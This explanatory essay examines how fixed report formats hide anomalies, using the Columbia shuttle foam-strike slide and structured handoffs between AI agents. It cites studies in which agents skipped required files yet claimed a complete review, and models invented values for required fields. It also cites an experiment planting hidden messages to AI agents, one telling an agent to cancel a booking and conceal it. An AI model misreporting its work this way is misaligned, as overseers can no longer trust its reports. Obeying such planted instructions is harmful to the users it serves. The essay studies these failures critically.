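# How rigid report formats bury anomalies, from the Columbia briefing slides to the structured outputs of AI agents

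## What report formats do to anomalies

A report format is the fixed arrangement a report must fit, such as a slide template, a paper form with boxes, or a list of fields that a computer checks before accepting the report. Engineers, radiologists and accountants use such formats. AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task) have recently begun to use them too, filling in forms for one another. The format determines in advance which findings get a headline, which get a sub-point and which have no place in the report. Findings that the form's designers did not foresee are the most likely to have no place.

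Suppose a company gives a batch of 200 supplier invoices to a group of AI agents. An orchestrator agent divides up the task and combines the results, and a worker agent checks the arithmetic on every invoice. The worker's report form has three fields: the number of invoices checked, the number of errors found, and pass or fail. The arithmetic is all correct, but three suppliers with no known connection to each other list the same bank account for payment. The worker enters 200, 0 and "pass", all of which are true. The orchestrator, which never opens the invoices, reads the report and releases the money.

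The shared account may be innocent. Small firms sometimes sell their unpaid invoices to a finance company, which then collects the money, so three clients of one finance company would share an account. The shared account may also be a sign of fraud. Nobody can tell from the report, and nothing later in the process will prompt anyone to look. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in a working agent system, covers similar incidents in which no task visibly failed, no detector raised an alert, and people discovered the trouble hours to months later.

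### Terms

An anomaly is an observation that does not fit expectations, whether or not anyone asked about it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the space shuttle, describes a similar NASA category, the "out-of-family" event, as performance outside the expected range or something not previously experienced. NASA also used "in-flight anomaly" as an official label that someone had to declare. In the ordinary sense of the word, an anomaly does not have to be declared, so the shared account is one even if every agent involved ignores it.

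A caveat limits how far a reader should trust a conclusion but doesn't forbid acting on it. "Four of the scans were partly illegible" would be a caveat on the worker's "pass". A blocker is an unresolved condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, split a blocker into a stop status, a prerequisite still open, an authority who can resolve it, and a fallback permitted in the meantime. For the invoices, this might mean that payment to three suppliers is stopped, someone still has to confirm their account details by telephone, the head of accounts decides, and everyone else can be paid today.

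The handoff is the message or document that passes one agent's work to the next. In the invoice example, it is the three filled boxes. A schema specifies which fields a report must or may contain and which values each may take, and software checks the report against it. If the invoice form were written as a schema, the software would reject "pass, but look at the bank accounts" in the third box.

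Published engineering advice contains handoffs almost as narrow. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes sample code in which a checking agent returns two fields, "passed" and "issues". The "issues" field leaves more room than the invoice form does. In a tighter sample, an agent looks up a customer's order, reads more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models count text) of history, and gives the main agent only the 50 to 100 it needs, which cover the order's status and purchase date. Anthropic reasonably wants to keep out irrelevant history, which degrades the main agent's answers, but the main agent would also miss any oddity elsewhere in that history.

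### Why fixed formats exist

Standard forms let readers put reports in one table and compare them. That advantage disappears when people use the same form in different ways. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's centers and contractors had used the agency's problem-reporting database differently, which prevented comparisons across it.

An omission is also easier to see in a fixed form than in free prose, because it leaves an empty box. This matters particularly for language models. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a text, and leading models could not do so reliably despite strong results on other benchmarks. They did better when a marker showed where text was missing, as an empty box does in a form. This suggests that part of the difficulty is having nothing there to attend to.

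Reports also have to suit the software that acts on them. A payment system can process "pass" but not a paragraph of misgivings. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this requirement hides uncertainty. The next component needs a single action, query, answer or field value, so an agent that still holds several hypotheses must commit to one, and the next agent treats it as settled.

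Orchestrators need some uniformity too. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Early instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one worker explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

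### Four ways to bury a finding

With small changes to the form, the invoices can illustrate each way in which a format buries a finding.

A format can rank the finding low. Suppose the form had twelve headings and a line for remarks at the bottom of the second page, and the worker mentioned the bank account there. The report would contain the finding, but a hurried reader would miss it. Similarly, the most important number on a Boeing slide about the foam that struck Columbia was at the very bottom.

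A rigid format can leave no place for a finding. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over another agent's interrupted work, describes such a case. On one repair task, the successor succeeded with a free-form summary and with the raw log, but failed with a structured record that left unclear what the earlier agent had validated. On another task, only the structured notes led to a solution, because the evidence happened to fit their fields. These are single matched cases, so they show that the loss happens but not how often.

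A format can force a false answer when the true answer is "unknown". If the invoice form had a yes-or-no box for "account holder matches supplier", a worker with no way to look up account holders would have to guess, and the orchestrator would treat the guess as fact. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models support tickets for untranscribed phone calls, with a required field for the customer's mood, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 filled in a mood 20 times out of 20. Requiring a minimum number of entries can have a similar effect. The open-weight models in *Padding to k* (2026) padded their lists to reach the minimum.

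Finally, a format can keep a finding but drop the fact that it should block an action. The orchestrator's note to the payment agent might read "three suppliers share account details, follow up after the payment run". In an example from Sun and colleagues, a reviewer flags that a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone may send it outside the company. The handoff calls the approval a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway. It is hard to tell how much the format contributes to such a loss. A form with a field for notes but none for conditions that must be met before acting encourages it, but an agent that paraphrases loosely can turn a blocker into a caveat in any format.

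### Silence that the format did not cause

Some reporters conceal gaps in their work. A worker checking invoices, for example, could open 140 and enter 200 on the form. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of those incomplete runs, between 59% and 96% depending on the model, ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. These counts don't show whether any agent intended to deceive. Either way, the fault lies with the reporter, who can put a false number in a box as easily as in a sentence.

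Other reporters never notice the anomaly. *Agon* (2026), an account of an autonomous research system, describes a trained robot policy that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, all recorded as normal completions. In other robotics experiments, the system had videos of grippers closing on air and treated them as ordinary evidence. A report field for anomalies would probably have been left empty in these cases.

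Omissions caused by a bad form are hardest to tell from those caused by narrow instructions, such as the invoice worker's instructions to check arithmetic. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measures the effect of narrow instructions when no form limits the answer. Four language models read 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a far more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the urgent finding in 8% and 9% of scenarios, and two Claude models did so in about half. When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the urgent finding. Shin generated the scenarios from templates and used language models as judges, so the exact rates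 deserve less weight than the size of the gap. However, on a subset of 24 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding 96% of the time even when instructed not to.

When Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule, a single narrow question produced the shortest answers (189 characters on average, against 1,770 for the open request) and the most omissions. Shin's best explanation is the scope of the answer, meaning how much the model sets out to report. A three-box form also narrows that scope, so narrow tasks and narrow forms may cause omissions partly for the same reason.

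Having a place to report an anomaly also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir et al., 2026), agents looked up facts on a simulated message board where, in most sessions, the experimenters had planted a message to a different AI. Some of these messages were harmful, such as an instruction to cancel a booking and hide the change. At every turn, the agent could choose from seven actions, one of which was notifying the user. When a harmful message appeared in plain text, agents told the user about a message to another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. In a matched group, the experimenters added one sentence asking to be told about messages addressed to other AI agents, and agents did so in 127 of 128 sessions. Both groups had the same actions available, so the difference comes from the instruction.

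### The test for an effect of format

An experimenter can show that a format buried a finding by changing only the format and keeping the reporter, the evidence and the instructions the same. For the invoices, the experimenter would give the same model the same 200 invoices and the same instruction many times, with the three boxes in half the runs and a short free paragraph in the other half, and count how often the shared account is reported to the orchestrator. The count for the boxes will be zero because they have no room for the account, so the result depends on the paragraphs. If most of them mention the account, the boxes kept the warning from reaching the company. If hardly any do, the account was left out because of the narrow instruction or the worker's inattention, and a new form alone would change little. The experimenter also needs a batch with no shared account, to detect a worker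 that raises an alarm whatever it reads.

Several experiments on AI agents come close to this. Usman kept the input and the question fixed and varied only the answer format, from free prose, to a schema that let the model decline any field, to a schema with compulsory fields and no option to decline. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which studies requirements passed from agent to agent, uses the same prompt skeleton in all its experimental arms. The orchestrator writes plain text in one arm and JSON, a common machine-readable text format, in another, with no checker in either. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) relays the same brief from agent to agent in five formats, from unconstrained prose to a fixed form with six keys, one of them for prohibitions. Some of the comparisons by Sun and colleagues are less useful here because their compression procedures change the number of handoffs, the framing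 and the schema together, so the resulting damage cannot be traced to the schema alone.

One weakness of the test is that a form with three boxes hints at what the reader wants, even when all workers get the same written instructions, and a worker may treat the boxes as an instruction. It still seems reasonable to count this as an effect of the format, since whoever designs the form controls the hint.

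Accidents don't allow a controlled test of a report format. Nobody can rerun the Columbia briefing with the same people and a better slide, so the case against the slide has to rest on documents and testimony about what its readers understood, and on a judgment about what they would have done with a clearer one.

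## The Columbia foam-strike slide

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with a crew of seven for a 16-day science mission. According to *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011), a NASA training academy case study, a piece of insulating foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch, along with at least two smaller pieces. The large piece hit the left wing. On 1 February, Columbia broke up over Texas during the period of maximum re-entry heating, according to FlightGlobal, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded from each of five separate kinds of evidence, including sensor readings, images and recovered debris, that the foam had broken open the leading edge of the wing, which let hot gas in during re-entry.

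Engineers had noticed the strike on launch film, and by 17 January they had a first estimate of where the debris had hit. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, then tried to work out how bad the damage was. They relied on Crater, a set of equations that predicts the depth, length and width of the gouge a piece of debris would leave in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, based on the debris's size, density, speed and angle. Boeing engineers set out the results in three slide decks, dated 21, 23 and 24 January. The earliest, *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface* (Ortiz, Green and colleagues, 2003), gave estimates of where and how fast the debris had hit. The 23 January deck, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), gave estimates of the damage, and its sixth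 slide later became famous.

### The slide line by line

The slide has a title and ten lines beneath it. "SOFI" stands for spray-on foam insulation, and the "ramp" is the wedge of foam that came off the tank. Dots in the table mark cuts.

| Level on the slide | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1, title | Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration |
| 2, large bullet | The existing SOFI on tile test data … was reviewed along with STS-87 … data |
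| 3, dash | Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly |
| 4, diamond | Initial penetration to described by normal velocity |
| 5, small bullet | Varies with volume/mass of projectile (e.g., 200ft/sec for 3cu. In) |
| 4, diamond | Significant energy is required for the softer SOFI particle to penetrate the … coating |
| 5, small bullet | Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity |
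| 4, diamond | Conversely, once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage |
| 5, small bullet | Minor variations in total energy … can cause significant tile damage |
| 3, dash | Flight condition is significantly outside of test database |
| 4, diamond | Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test |

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of evidence, posted a close reading of the slide on his website in March 2003 and expanded it into a booklet, *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (Tufte, 2003). There he counted six levels of hierarchy in 11 simple sentences. The sixth level is the parentheses around the figure of 200 feet per second.

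The key word in the title is "conservatism". Engineers call an estimate conservative when it errs toward predicting too much damage, so a manager who saw only the title could reasonably conclude that the tiles were in better shape than predicted. Tufte pointed out that the title refers to the choice of test models used to predict the damage, not to the predicted damage itself.

The title matters more because of the previous slide, where Parker and colleagues list Crater's results for nine combinations of tile and location. In six of the nine, the calculated gouge is deeper than the tile is thick. At one spot, Crater calculated a 4.7-inch gouge in a tile no more than 2.8 inches thick. The engineers added that Crater was designed to be conservative and had calculated damage for test conditions that produced none. The sixth slide contains the evidence for that remark, so it gave managers their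 reason to discount an alarming table.

A reader learns from the large bullet only that the engineers reviewed the tests behind Crater and some further tests that Southwest Research, a laboratory, had run in connection with an earlier flight, STS-87. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's reprint has "STS-107", Columbia's last flight, instead of "STS-87", so its readers could think that somebody had run tests for the strike in question.

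The dash below it supports the title. In the tests, Crater predicted that foam would get through a tile's hard coating more often or more deeply than it did. The next diamond contains a typo ("to" for "is") and means that penetration depends on how fast the foam moves straight into the tile, rather than along it. The speed required varies with the size of the piece, and a 3-cubic-inch piece needs about 200 feet per second. The diamond after that explains that the coating usually survives because foam is soft and the coating is hard.

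A small bullet beneath this reassurance contains a vague "it". Grammatically the pronoun could mean penetration of the coating, but the Board took it to mean damage to the protective tiles. On either reading, this is the first line where the engineers concede that foam can do harm, and they refer to the harm only as "it". In the next two lines they warn that once foam is through the coating it can badly damage the tile, and that small increases in energy can make the damage much worse. These warnings count against the title, yet the engineers indented them under the statement that Crater overpredicts. An indented line in an outline is normally a detail of the line above it, so the layout presents the two warnings as details of a reassurance.

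"Significant" or "significantly" appears five times on the slide. It describes, in order, the size of Crater's error in small tests, the energy that foam needs to break the coating, the damage that follows (twice), and the difference between the tests and the real strike. Tufte wrote that the meanings range from an effect detectable only in a largely irrelevant calibration study, through damage that kills everyone aboard, to a 640-fold difference. None of the five uses refers to statistical significance. A reader who skims will give them all about the same weight.

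### 1,920 cubic inches against 3

The last two lines concern the gap between the tests and the flight. Parker and colleagues had assumed a block of foam measuring 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece, at 3 cubic inches. At the density the engineers used, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, the block would weigh about 2.7 pounds and the test piece less than two grams, so at the same speed the block would carry 640 times the energy. According to the Board, later analysis reduced the factor to 400, which implies a piece of about 1,200 cubic inches. The smaller estimate does not make the comparison valid, because a model built on pieces of 3 cubic inches is no better established at 1,200 than at 1,920.

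Everything above those two lines comes from tests with small pieces of foam. Crater's predictions were too high in those tests, so the engineers expected them to be too high for Columbia as well. The inference holds only if Crater errs in the same direction for foam several hundred times larger, and the engineers had no test that could show this.

The speed needed to break the tile's coating shows how tests on small pieces of foam could mislead. One of the deck's calculations for Columbia uses an impact speed of 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees, so the foam's speed straight into the tile is about 125 feet per second. A 3-cubic-inch piece would not get through, because it needs about 200 feet per second to break the coating. But on the next slide, the engineers estimated that a piece the size of the ramp needs only 33. By their own figures, the foam would easily break the coating,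 after which a little extra energy does a lot more damage. The figure of 33 was an estimate for a size that nobody had tested, but it shows that size could reverse the answer.

The 640-fold gap is a caveat that applies to every other line on the slide, including the title. The engineers listed it as one more result of the review, at the same level as Crater's overprediction, and put the actual figures one level lower. The number 640 isn't on the slide, so readers had to do the division themselves.

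The people using Crater may not have realized how far outside its range they were working. Boeing had recently moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and the Board found that this was the first mission on which the Houston engineers ran such an analysis without guidance from their more experienced colleagues in California. Nobody asked them, though they might have warned against using Crater for a piece this large.

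### The same content as a paragraph

A plain-prose version of the slide might read as follows.

> We cannot tell from the tests how much damage the foam did to the tiles, or whether Crater's estimate for Columbia is too high or too low. The piece that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the largest test piece. In the tests, Crater overestimated how easily foam would get through the tile's hard coating. Soft foam needs a lot of energy to break that coating, and a 3-cubic-inch piece must hit at about 200 feet per second, measured perpendicular to the tile. But the speed needed depends on the size of the piece, and a large enough piece moving fast enough will break through. Once it does, it can badly damage the tile, and a little more energy can make the damage much worse.

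The paragraph is about 145 words, and the slide is about 125. Only the paragraph's opening and closing sentences add anything of substance to the slide. They state a conclusion that the engineers did not draw there, but that follows from the slide's last line.

Most of the change from slide to prose comes from the connecting words. A writer who puts "however" or "therefore" between two statements has to decide how one bears on the other. On the slide, the engineers could list Crater's overprediction and the gap in the test data under the same bullet without deciding which should govern the conclusion. Once the two are in adjoining sentences, "conservatism" becomes hard to defend. The prose version also specifies what "it" refers to and replaces each "significant" with a number or a plainer word.

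The paragraph was written with hindsight, though. A writer who already believed the tiles were fine could have started with the overprediction and ended with "although the ramp was larger than the test pieces". Prose makes the contradiction easier for both writer and reader to notice, but a writer can still bury it.

### Tufte's argument against the format

Tufte used the slide as the main case in a general argument against presentation software. He started from how little fits on a slide. Projected type has to be large, and the standard designs leave only 30 to 40 percent of each slide for content unique to it. The text slides he collected from the internet had a median of 40 words, which takes about eight seconds to read silently.

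To fit the space, presenters shorten sentences to phrases and cut the words that make a statement precise. "Tile Penetration" in the slide's title, for example, could refer to a prediction, a test result or the actual state of Columbia's wing.

Presenters then arrange the phrases as bullets within bullets. Tufte relied here on a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article about corporate planning by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley, who argued that a list can express only sequence, priority or membership of a group. Their example is a five-year plan with three bullets: gain market share, raise profits, introduce more new products. These bullets could describe a plan in which new products bring in market share and profits, or one in which windfall profits pay for new products and for advertising that wins market share.

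Tufte argues that the reasoning disappears because the list has no place for it. The reasoning about Columbia was a short chain. The mass, speed and angle of the debris determine its energy, the energy and the point of impact determine the damage, and the damage determines how dangerous re-entry will be. The slide instead gives readers a ranking of phrases, with the title ranked highest. Tufte called the title "an exercise in misdirection" that the text below gradually undermines, and proposed replacing it with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

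Tufte's argument about limited space fits this slide worst. By his own count, the 26 slides in the three Boeing decks had a median of 97 words, more than twice the figure for slides on the internet. The engineers printed the crucial number and had room to calculate the ratio as well. The problem was the order and rank of the lines, so the later steps of his argument, about bullets and lost reasoning, explain most of it.

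Tufte had some evidence for those steps in the several hundred e-mails that lower-level NASA engineers wrote about the possible danger during the flight. About 90 percent were in ordinary paragraphs, and the rest used bullet lists with only two or three levels, whereas every text slide in the Boeing decks had four to six. The e-mails show that NASA engineers could discuss the problem without deep outlines. They are weaker evidence that the outlines caused the trouble, because an e-mail to a colleague and a briefing for managers also differ in purpose and audience.

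Several readers of Tufte's website blamed the writers. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, objected that the unclear "it" and the faulty inference from 3 cubic inches to 1,920 would have been just as bad in a word processor. David Glover, a former advertising writer, showed that bullets could convey the warning. His three bullets said that the tests used small pieces of foam, that the foam that hit Columbia was much larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." A second slide recommended finding out by any available means, such as spy satellites or a spacewalk. Glover's estimate that the foam was only 10 to 20 times the size of the test pieces was far too low, but his slide is still clearer about the danger than Boeing's.

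In the discussion thread where these comments appeared, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Tufte (2003) replied that some tools are worse than others whoever uses them. Blaming only the users, he argued, would mean believing that nearly all PowerPoint users are stupid and nearly all users of other methods are not. This answers a general claim about PowerPoint, but not Glover's example. Glover moved the caveat to the top by changing only the writing, so the slide format permitted a good report. At most, the Boeing slide shows that the format made a bad report easy to produce and hard to recognize.

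When another reader asked for objective comparisons between PowerPoint and other ways of explaining things, Tufte joked that the world was already running a huge uncontrolled trial on unwilling patients. He also called the Board's experience a "fairly clean test", but it was not controlled, because the Board never saw the same engineers present the same analysis both in PowerPoint and in another form.

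### "Engineering by Viewgraphs"

The Board printed Tufte's annotated slide on page 191 of its August 2003 report, in a box headed "Engineering by Viewgraphs" (viewgraphs are overhead transparencies). The box repeats Tufte's main points about the levels, the title, the vague words and the figures at the bottom. It also repeats his complaint that cubic inches are written three ways on the slide, as "3cu. In", "1920cu in" and "3 cu in". The Board added a warning that such carelessness in engineering can easily lead to real errors. The box largely follows Tufte's reading, so it is not an independent analysis of the slide.

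The Board itself wrote that when engineers condense an analysis to fit a standard form or an overhead slide, "information is inevitably lost", and a line's position and wording can misrepresent its importance. Explanations and supporting detail then drop out as the material passes from analysts to middle managers to senior leaders. The Board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read this slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. How much the slide influenced NASA's managers is disputed.

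Because the finding mentions standard forms, it applies well beyond PowerPoint. Any summary inevitably loses information, even a good paragraph, so the more useful part of the finding is that placement can change how important the remaining information seems. The Boeing slide kept the crucial number intact but gave it little prominence.

During the investigation, NASA officials also repeatedly gave board members slides when they expected technical reports. The board treated the "endemic" use of slides as an example of poor technical communication at the agency. This is better evidence of a general practice than a single slide, but it doesn't show how often the practice hid something dangerous.

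NASA partly accepted the criticism. Harris (2004), in *Missing the Point*, reported that the agency sometimes banned PowerPoint briefings and required narrative reports for some technical work. Ralph Roe, who directed a new NASA center for independent safety reviews, told Harris that slides were good for highlights and status reports but should always be backed by a written engineering report, because writing at length "add[s] some rigor". Tufte still criticized the slides for a July 2006 shuttle launch, which summarized the extensive work to fix the foam problem. He found that the main slides generally lacked units of measurement, while the backup slides at the end had more numbers and better analysis.

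Tufte's reading and the Board's box both focus on the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC). Parker and colleagues covered the RCC panels two slides later. They had no test data for foam striking RCC, so they used data from ice. Their table gives a predicted depth of 0.28 inches for an impact at 20 degrees, and a line below it gives the panel thickness as 0.233 inches, so the prediction, taken at face value, was a hole through the panel. The engineers wrote that the maximum reported angle, 21 degrees, was not a problem because foam is softer than ice. The slide's title names only the topic and the database, so a reader had to compare a table cell with a line of text to notice the predicted hole. The summary at the end of the deck gave the result as "RCC damage limited to coating based on soft SOFI".

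## How far the slide explains the decision

On 22 January 2003, NASA's managers stopped an attempt to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit, and on 24 January they accepted that the foam strike did not endanger the flight. The slide comes from a deck dated 23 January, so it cannot have influenced the decision about the photographs.

### The order of events

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed both decisions from e-mails, logs and transcripts. In the table below, "debris team" means the Debris Assessment Team. The Mission Evaluation Room provided engineering support to Mission Control, and the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired, had operational control of the flight.

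| Date | Images of the wing | Analysis and briefings |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Photo analysts ask for images | Managers see little cause for concern and put off the analysis |
| 18–19 January | An engineer asks whether the crew will inspect the wing and gets no answer | Boeing engineers work through the weekend and run Crater |
| 21 January | The debris team asks for images by two routes | The Mission Management Team has its first recorded discussion of the strike |
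| 22 January | NASA cancels its request to the military at 8:30 a.m. | Ham asks colleagues whether lost foam can endanger the shuttle at all |
| 23 January | A flight director calls the matter "a dead issue" | Date on the deck with the famous slide |
| 24 January | | The debris team briefs the Mission Evaluation Room at 7:00 a.m., and the Mission Management Team hears a summary at 8:00 |
| 29 January | NASA headquarters accepts an offer of military images at low priority, and none follow | |

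Ham had several reasons for not pursuing images of the shuttle that did not depend on an estimate of the damage. When she learned on 22 January that the military was looking into getting images, she asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, and they knew of none. She never asked the debris team, which was analyzing the strike and badly wanted the images, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some, and that the program didn't want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning the shuttle toward a camera would interrupt the science experiments.

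Managers had also formed a view of the damage before anyone had estimated it. On the afternoon of 17 January, before the analysis had started, the Mission Evaluation Room logged the toughness of RCC, the material of the wing's leading edge, as a main reason for the low level of concern.

Even a clear warning on 24 January might have come too late. At the Board's request, NASA studied how it could have rescued the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis. In the study, astronauts find the hole on a spacewalk on 20 January, ground crews then work around the clock, and Atlantis is ready to launch on 10 February. Columbia's crew could have kept carbon dioxide at a tolerable level until 15 February. If the spacewalk had taken place on 25 January, the day after the briefing, work at the same pace would have made Atlantis ready on about 15 February. That would have left no margin, and the crew would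 have started saving supplies five days later than in the study. The Board called a rescue conceivable if managers had been sure of the damage before 22 January. NASA rated the alternative, a repair in orbit, "high risk".

### From forty minutes to three

The 7:00 briefing took 40 minutes, even though the presentation had been cut considerably to fit the schedule. The debris team showed slides on five damage scenarios and had not finished a sixth. According to the Board, the engineers stressed that they didn't know where the debris had hit and that they had used Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than its test pieces. Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, therefore heard the engineers say aloud the caveat about size in the slide's last line. How forcefully they said it is less certain, since the Board also found that nobody presented or discussed the assumptions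 in full.

An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team, without the slides. The summary was the third topic of the meeting and took about three minutes. Earlier in the meeting, an official had reported telling Columbia's crew that there were "no concerns" about the strike.

The transcript shows that McCormack left out the most important caveat, that the foam was far outside Crater's range. He called Crater "their official evaluation tool" and said there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle. A listener would have thought that the engineers had a sound method but imprecise measurements to put into it.

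McCormack said "we do not see any kind of safety of flight issue here yet", and limited this to what the engineers had looked at. Ham restated it without his qualifications as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". When McCormack said that the shuttle might have lost an entire tile, she asked whether that would be only a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair between flights, and he agreed. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, added that he saw no danger. Some people listening by telephone complained that they couldn't hear him, so Ham summarized his view and asked for questions. The Board judged that the recordings show a noticeable "rush" by Ham toward a conclusion she had already reached.

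The records of the meeting are even shorter. The conclusion in the Mission Evaluation Room's log was that there was no apparent safety-of-flight issue but a good chance of tile repairs. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the strike, so a colleague who missed the meeting and relied on them would not have known it was discussed.

Three minutes would have been enough for the caveat, since "They used a model tested on pieces 640 times smaller, so they can't be sure" takes a few seconds to say. The time limit forced McCormack to choose, and he gave the answer but left out the weakness of the method. He used ordinary speech, without bullets or hierarchy, so PowerPoint can't be blamed for the omission at this step.

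The question Ham kept asking probably did more harm than the time limit. It allowed only two answers: the strike was a safety-of-flight issue, or it was a maintenance issue. The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. With only two answers available, that counted as "no issue", just as proof that the shuttle was safe would have, because the meeting worked like a form with a yes-or-no box and no room for "we can't tell".

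Managers didn't treat the two answers equally either, because they expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The Board imagined a manager asking the reverse: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The debris team could not have done so without images. The demand for proof also made it harder to get images, because the team needed them to show how bad the damage might be. A contractor's manager had told the team's co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", and most team members shrugged when the Board asked them to define that phrase.

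In this report's terms, the missing images were a caveat on the analysis, and nobody had made them a blocker on re-entry. The Board recommended that NASA require imaging in orbit on every shuttle flight, so that engineers would not have to argue for it.

### Tiles and the leading edge

The slide is about tiles, so even a perfect version would have warned managers about the wrong part of the wing. However, NASA might also have found the hole in the leading edge from images taken to check the tiles.

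The debris team had spent little time on RCC. Its study of the debris's path produced 15 possible strike regions and angles, with 12 on tiles and one on the RCC leading edge, at 21 degrees. The tool for RCC, based on tests with ice, predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, but the team discounted this for foam. Some engineers on the team were uncomfortable with that judgment, but nobody did further analysis.

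The Board found that the briefings did not address RCC damage and that no manager asked about it. This slightly overstates the case, since the Boeing deck had a slide on RCC and McCormack told the Mission Management Team that "we don't see any issue if it hit the RCC". He also made a garbled remark about "possible coating damage", which resembles the deck's summary line limiting RCC damage to the coating. If he got it from there, the managers heard a conclusion from the deck without the ice data or the 21-degree angle.

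Managers already thought RCC was safe. On 17 January a contractor's manager had e-mailed colleagues that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage". Schomburg, whom managers consulted most, was an expert on tiles, not RCC, and the Board noted that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two.

### Objections to Tufte

The most common reply to Tufte is that people can use any tool badly. Annetta Cheek, a plain-language specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read out their slides are just poor speakers who would otherwise read out note cards. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) describes how a firm called Communication Partners rewrote the Boeing slide, also in PowerPoint. The rewrite replaces the nested bullets with three experiments, each with its source, results and conclusion. It puts a clear conclusion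 in the title and again at the bottom, so a reader learns that the tests were not enough to support any claim about the shuttle's safety. Like David Glover's three bullets, the rewrite shows that the software allows a clear warning. However, the firm knew how the flight had ended, so it had no doubt about which line to put in the title.

A more damaging objection is that the engineers had not concluded that Columbia was in danger. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the debris team and had pressed hardest for images, e-mailed his managers on 26 January about the last scenario, a gouge about 30 inches long near the landing gear door. He wrote that the tiles and door would probably be damaged but that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed with the completed analyses, and all of them did. The slide's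 title fairly stated what its writers believed. A clearer slide might have shown how little evidence supported that belief, but it would not have revealed a warning, because the engineers were not trying to give one.

The debris team left one message off its slides for reasons unrelated to PowerPoint. On 23 January it discussed adding a slide in support of its request for images. Many members still thought the request valid and wanted the managers to hear it, but they had just learned that there would be no images and eventually dropped the idea.

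Other critics blame NASA's culture. William Drenttel, in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003), argued that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor, because many people at NASA and Boeing had thought the foam was dangerous and the agency's culture had led others to ignore them. He quoted an interview in which Tufte said, "It's not that PowerPoint brought the Columbia down", but complained that the method of presentation had broken the argument into tiny fragments.

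The e-mails support Drenttel. On 21 January Rocha wrote in plain sentences that without better images the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent this through his own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers came to see the images as something engineers would like but the flight did not need. After the request was refused, he wrote that the refusal was "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Debris team members told investigators that they expected ridicule if they spoke up. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, used a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center to test landings with two flat tires, a possible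 result of damage near the landing gear. He sent the favorable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers.

Ham did receive one clear warning in prose. On 22 January, about an hour after the cancellation, she asked whether NASA could say that lost foam was never dense enough to endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, replied that afternoon with a message beginning "NO". He explained that foam damage could cause the orbiter to lose part of its structure during re-entry, and listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Senior managers didn't follow up the problem, although the Board concluded from this and similar messages that they understood how serious it could be.

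### Tufte and the Return to Flight Task Group

Tufte answered his critics by writing that "matched up against alternative tools, PowerPoint loses." He cited the Board and the Return to Flight Task Group, whose experienced members, he wrote, had examined hundreds of slide decks from an agency well practiced in PowerPoint. By his account, both groups concluded that PowerPoint was the wrong tool for engineering reports and that technical reports were better.

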